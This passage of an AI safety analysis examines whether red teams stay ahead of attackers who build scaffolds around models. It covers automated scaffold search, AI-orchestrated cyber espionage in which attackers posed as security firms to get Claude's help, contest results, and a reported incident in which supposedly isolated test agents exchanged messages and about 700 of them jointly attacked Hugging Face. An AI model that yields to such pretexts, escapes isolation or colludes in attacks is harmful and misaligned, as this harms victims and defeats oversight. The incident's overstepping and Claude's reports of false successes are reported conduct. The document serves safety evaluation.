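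On other tasks, the scaffolding designs that Hu and colleagues found beat the best hand-made ones by 13.6 points out of 100 in reading comprehension and by 14.4% in maths. But the designs ran on GPT-3.5, which was a weak model even then, so better scaffolding may have helped it more than it would help current models.

Later methods mostly keep this loop and change what the designing model, or proposer, gets to see. *PluginRSI* (2026) gives a version that can be written as

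H\_t ~ Proposer(Ĥ, T(Ĥ))

Here Ĥ is the best design found before round t, T(Ĥ) is the record of what the model did inside that design, and H\_t is the proposer's next attempt.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to propose new designs. They gave it a folder with the code, scores and detailed logs of every earlier design. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tried about 60 designs in 20 rounds.

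They first tested the method on sorting texts into categories, with gpt-oss-120b doing the sorting. The best design the search found was right 48.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-made design, and it added less than a quarter as much text to its prompts. It did 16 points better at predicting criminal charges from case descriptions but 2 points worse on a chemistry task.

The proposer did much better with logs of earlier designs, which can show why a design failed and not just that it did. When it saw only the code and scores of those designs, its median design scored 34.6%. With the logs, the median was 50.0%.

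A single scaffold design raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level maths problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. This matters for safety cases because an attacker could develop a scaffold on a cheap open model and then move it to a better one. Lee and colleagues also report that their design ranked first among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, but Zeng and colleagues found that rankings on Terminal-Bench depend a lot on luck. Agents still have room to improve on Terminal-Bench 2, where GPT-5 scores between 33.9% and 49.6% depending on the scaffold, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

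Other researchers have already extended the method. *HarnessFlow* (2026) uses a tree search to decide which design to refine next, and *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains the proposer while leaving the working model unchanged. *AutoRef* (2026) adapted the *Meta-Harness* instructions to image generation within about six months, which shows how easily a published search method can spread.

Most of the cost comes from testing the designs. Testing 60 designs with 50 runs each takes 3,000 runs. At AISI's prices for a long attack on a simulated network, that would cost about $3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $255,000 with one of the closed Anthropic models, excluding the proposer. Short exercises cost far less. The hacking experiment by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, which used them, cost $36.

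### Whether cheap search helps the red team

If searching takes fewer resources for both sides, the red team won't necessarily keep its lead, as the earlier example of the one-in-5,000 trick shows. The red team had a 2% chance of finding the trick with 100 designs, and the attackers had a 0.4% chance with 20. The safety case fails if only the attackers find it, which also has a chance of about 0.4%.

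Now suppose automated search lets both sides try 30 times as many designs. The red team's chance rises to 45% and the attackers' to 11%. The chance that only the attackers find the trick is

0.11 × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 6%

which is about 16 times higher than before, even though the red team still tries five times as many designs. If search becomes 300 times as productive instead, the red team almost certainly finds the trick, and the chance that only the attackers have it falls to about 0.2%. Cheap search can therefore hurt the red team at first and help it later.

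Real searches are probably less productive than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that every design is an independent attempt. Lee and colleagues observed that their proposer often started from a strong earlier design, and 3,000 variations on a few ideas are much less likely to include a rare trick than 3,000 separate ideas.

In this kind of search, a red team has the advantage of knowing the answers to its own exercises. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), the proposer can read correct solutions to the practice tasks when it works out why a design failed. An attacker searching for an unknown flaw has no such solutions, but can still practise on a copy of the real target.

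Attackers gain an advantage over time. Lee and colleagues think their approach became practical only after coding agents improved in early 2026, and they expect it to keep improving as the agents do. A developer can use its strongest unreleased model as the proposer, which should put it ahead on release day. A year later, attackers may have a better proposer than the developer used, and they can use it to find scaffolding for the old model. The developer can repeat the search with the new proposer, but this helps little once the weights are public.

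### What attackers have built

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a scaffold built around Claude Code that divided each attack among several copies of the model, tracked progress and carried information from one session to the next. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

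Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. The attackers chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The attackers got Claude to do this work by pretending to be from legitimate security firms. Claude's reports also included false successes, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

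Testing had anticipated this only in outline. When Anthropic announced the campaign, it wrote that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It said it had expected attackers' use of AI to develop, but that the speed at which this happened at scale stood out. That kind of forecast is much weaker than a red team building an equivalent scaffold and measuring what it can do, and the company's account doesn't mention such a test. Anthropic's 2025 policy also set no threshold for cyber attacks, so there was no published limit that the campaign could have shown to be wrong.

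The group does not seem to have discovered any technique that a red team could not. It relied mostly on open-source security tools, and its own code connected them to the model. Researchers and hobbyists had entered autonomous hacking agents in a public contest six months earlier. The group added the organisation needed to run many agents against many live targets at once, which is hard to observe in a test that gives one agent one exercise.

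In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The state-sponsored group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to its scaffolding.

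Most of the others used AI for simpler work. The most common use was for malware and similar tools, at 69% of the accounts, while only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. A red team that matched the typical attacker in this group would still have missed what the most dangerous one could do. The share of actors that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

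By September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the state-sponsored group's way of operating had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Some attackers built their own frameworks, and others downloaded public ones that do much the same job. Three cases from Anthropic show the range:

- A Russian espionage operation had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware when they did. People mainly stepped in to adjust the instructions that the agents followed.
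- A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group tested its attacks on its own copies of the products.
- The activist hacker with the stolen keys, working alone, used a framework of cooperating agents and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics.

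In all these operations people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Anthropic says none depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones. None of the cyber cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards.

Google saw a similar change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described attackers who mainly used AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware writing. Three months later, the group reported that a suspected China-linked actor had used ready-made agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework had a memory system that let the agent choose its next tool based on what it had already found. Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes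 criminals developed with AI, but it inferred AI use from the style of the code, which gives little information about any scaffold.

These cases suggest that attackers more often copy and connect existing parts than invent better ones. A red team can download the same parts, but it could fall behind if it retests slowly, because the approach spread from one state-sponsored group to lone individuals in under a year. Companies can report only what they detect, so an attacker who runs an open model on private computers could have a much better scaffold without appearing in any of these reports.

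### Paying outsiders to beat the evaluators

Attackers don't publish their scores, but other outsiders do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples of evaluations that greatly understated what a model could do. Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory flaw in its CyberSecEval 2 tests, and Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. On InterCode CTF, the high school exercises that Wei, Stroebl and colleagues later used, earlier work reported up to 40% with GPT-4o. A team at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

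Palisade then invited others to improve on its own agents. In March 2025 it ran a 48-hour contest with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises, in which AI agents competed against about 400 mostly human teams. The prize pool was $7,500. Palisade had chosen the 20 exercises so that its purpose-built agent would solve about half.

That agent solved 14. Four others each solved 19, though their builders had put very different amounts of work into them. The team behind CAI, a start-up's entry, had spent about 500 hours on development, while one individual had spent 17 hours adapting existing agents. Palisade's second entry was just Claude Code with instructions for this kind of exercise. *CAI* (2025) reports that its agent was active for only about three hours and won $750 for coming first among the AI teams.

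If Palisade had relied on its purpose-built agent, it would have underestimated what AI could do by at least five exercises. It didn't need outsiders to discover this, because its own off-the-shelf entry tied with the best outside entries. The top agents solved 19 of the 20 exercises, so the contest was too easy to show which of them was better.

CAI did much better than Palisade in a harder contest a week later, solving 20 of 62 exercises while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's software wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the exercises required. That left about 21 exercises Palisade could attempt. If CAI solved the same share of those as it did overall, it solved about 7, only 2 more than Palisade's best agent. Most of the gap may therefore come from this one limitation, which Palisade's team hadn't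 fixed before entering the contest. Goemans and colleagues tell evaluators to fix this sort of spurious failure.

Both contests compared complete agents rather than different scaffolds around one fixed model, so they can't show how much of any gap came from scaffolding. They do show that prizes attract only some of the people a red team wants to hear from. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although CAI's makers got in touch on their own. Palisade suspects that the others already had customers and didn't need publicity. Criminals with a good private scaffold have even less reason to enter.

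Petrov and Volkov recommend such contests as a supplement to in-house testing. A developer could hold one before release, with vetted entrants and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. This would give the red team some of the attackers' advantage in numbers at little expense, but it would give more people early access to a potentially dangerous model.

### Strategies that AI agents devise

Clymer and colleagues want a red team to be competitive with AI systems themselves, and an incident in July 2026 shows why. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had, in effect, built their own scaffold of many cooperating copies. A red team that tests only the arrangements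 people have thought of would have missed this one. The incident happened during testing, so tests can reveal such strategies, but OpenAI says it linked the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

### A record that would settle the question

Published results rarely show whether a red team was ahead of attackers, because they don't follow the same model over time. The jumps in scores on CyberSecEval 2 and InterCode CTF come closest, but the people who ran the first tests may not have tried very hard. The jumps show that a casual evaluation can be badly wrong, but they don't show that a determined red team would be.

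Goemans, Altman and colleagues call for better measurements of how much systems gain over their base models, and for research that tracks this difference and forecasts it. For the question of who leads, a developer could publish its red team's best score on a fixed set of proxy tasks on the day of release. An independent body could then search for better designs, collect those that others publish, and report the best score after three, six and twelve months. The attackers' possible lead after t months would be

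L(t) = best score known after t months − red team's best score at release

Suppose the red team reaches 42% at release, and the best known score rises to 44% after three months, 47% after six and 58% after twelve. A developer that retests every six months would have needed a margin of at least 5 points for this model, and one that published the weights would have needed at least 16 for the first year alone. One model is weak evidence, but ten such records would show whether gains usually arrive slowly or in jumps.

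For a fair comparison, the evaluators would have to use the same model version and token limit throughout, and rerun both designs on tasks that neither search had used.

Such a record would cover what outsiders can find, but not attackers' private methods. A company that disrupts an attack and recovers enough detail about the attacker's scaffold could rebuild it in a secure setting and run it on the tasks the company's red team used before release. If the red team's best design had scored at least as well, the team was ahead of that attacker. If not, the company would know how many points its tests had fallen short by.
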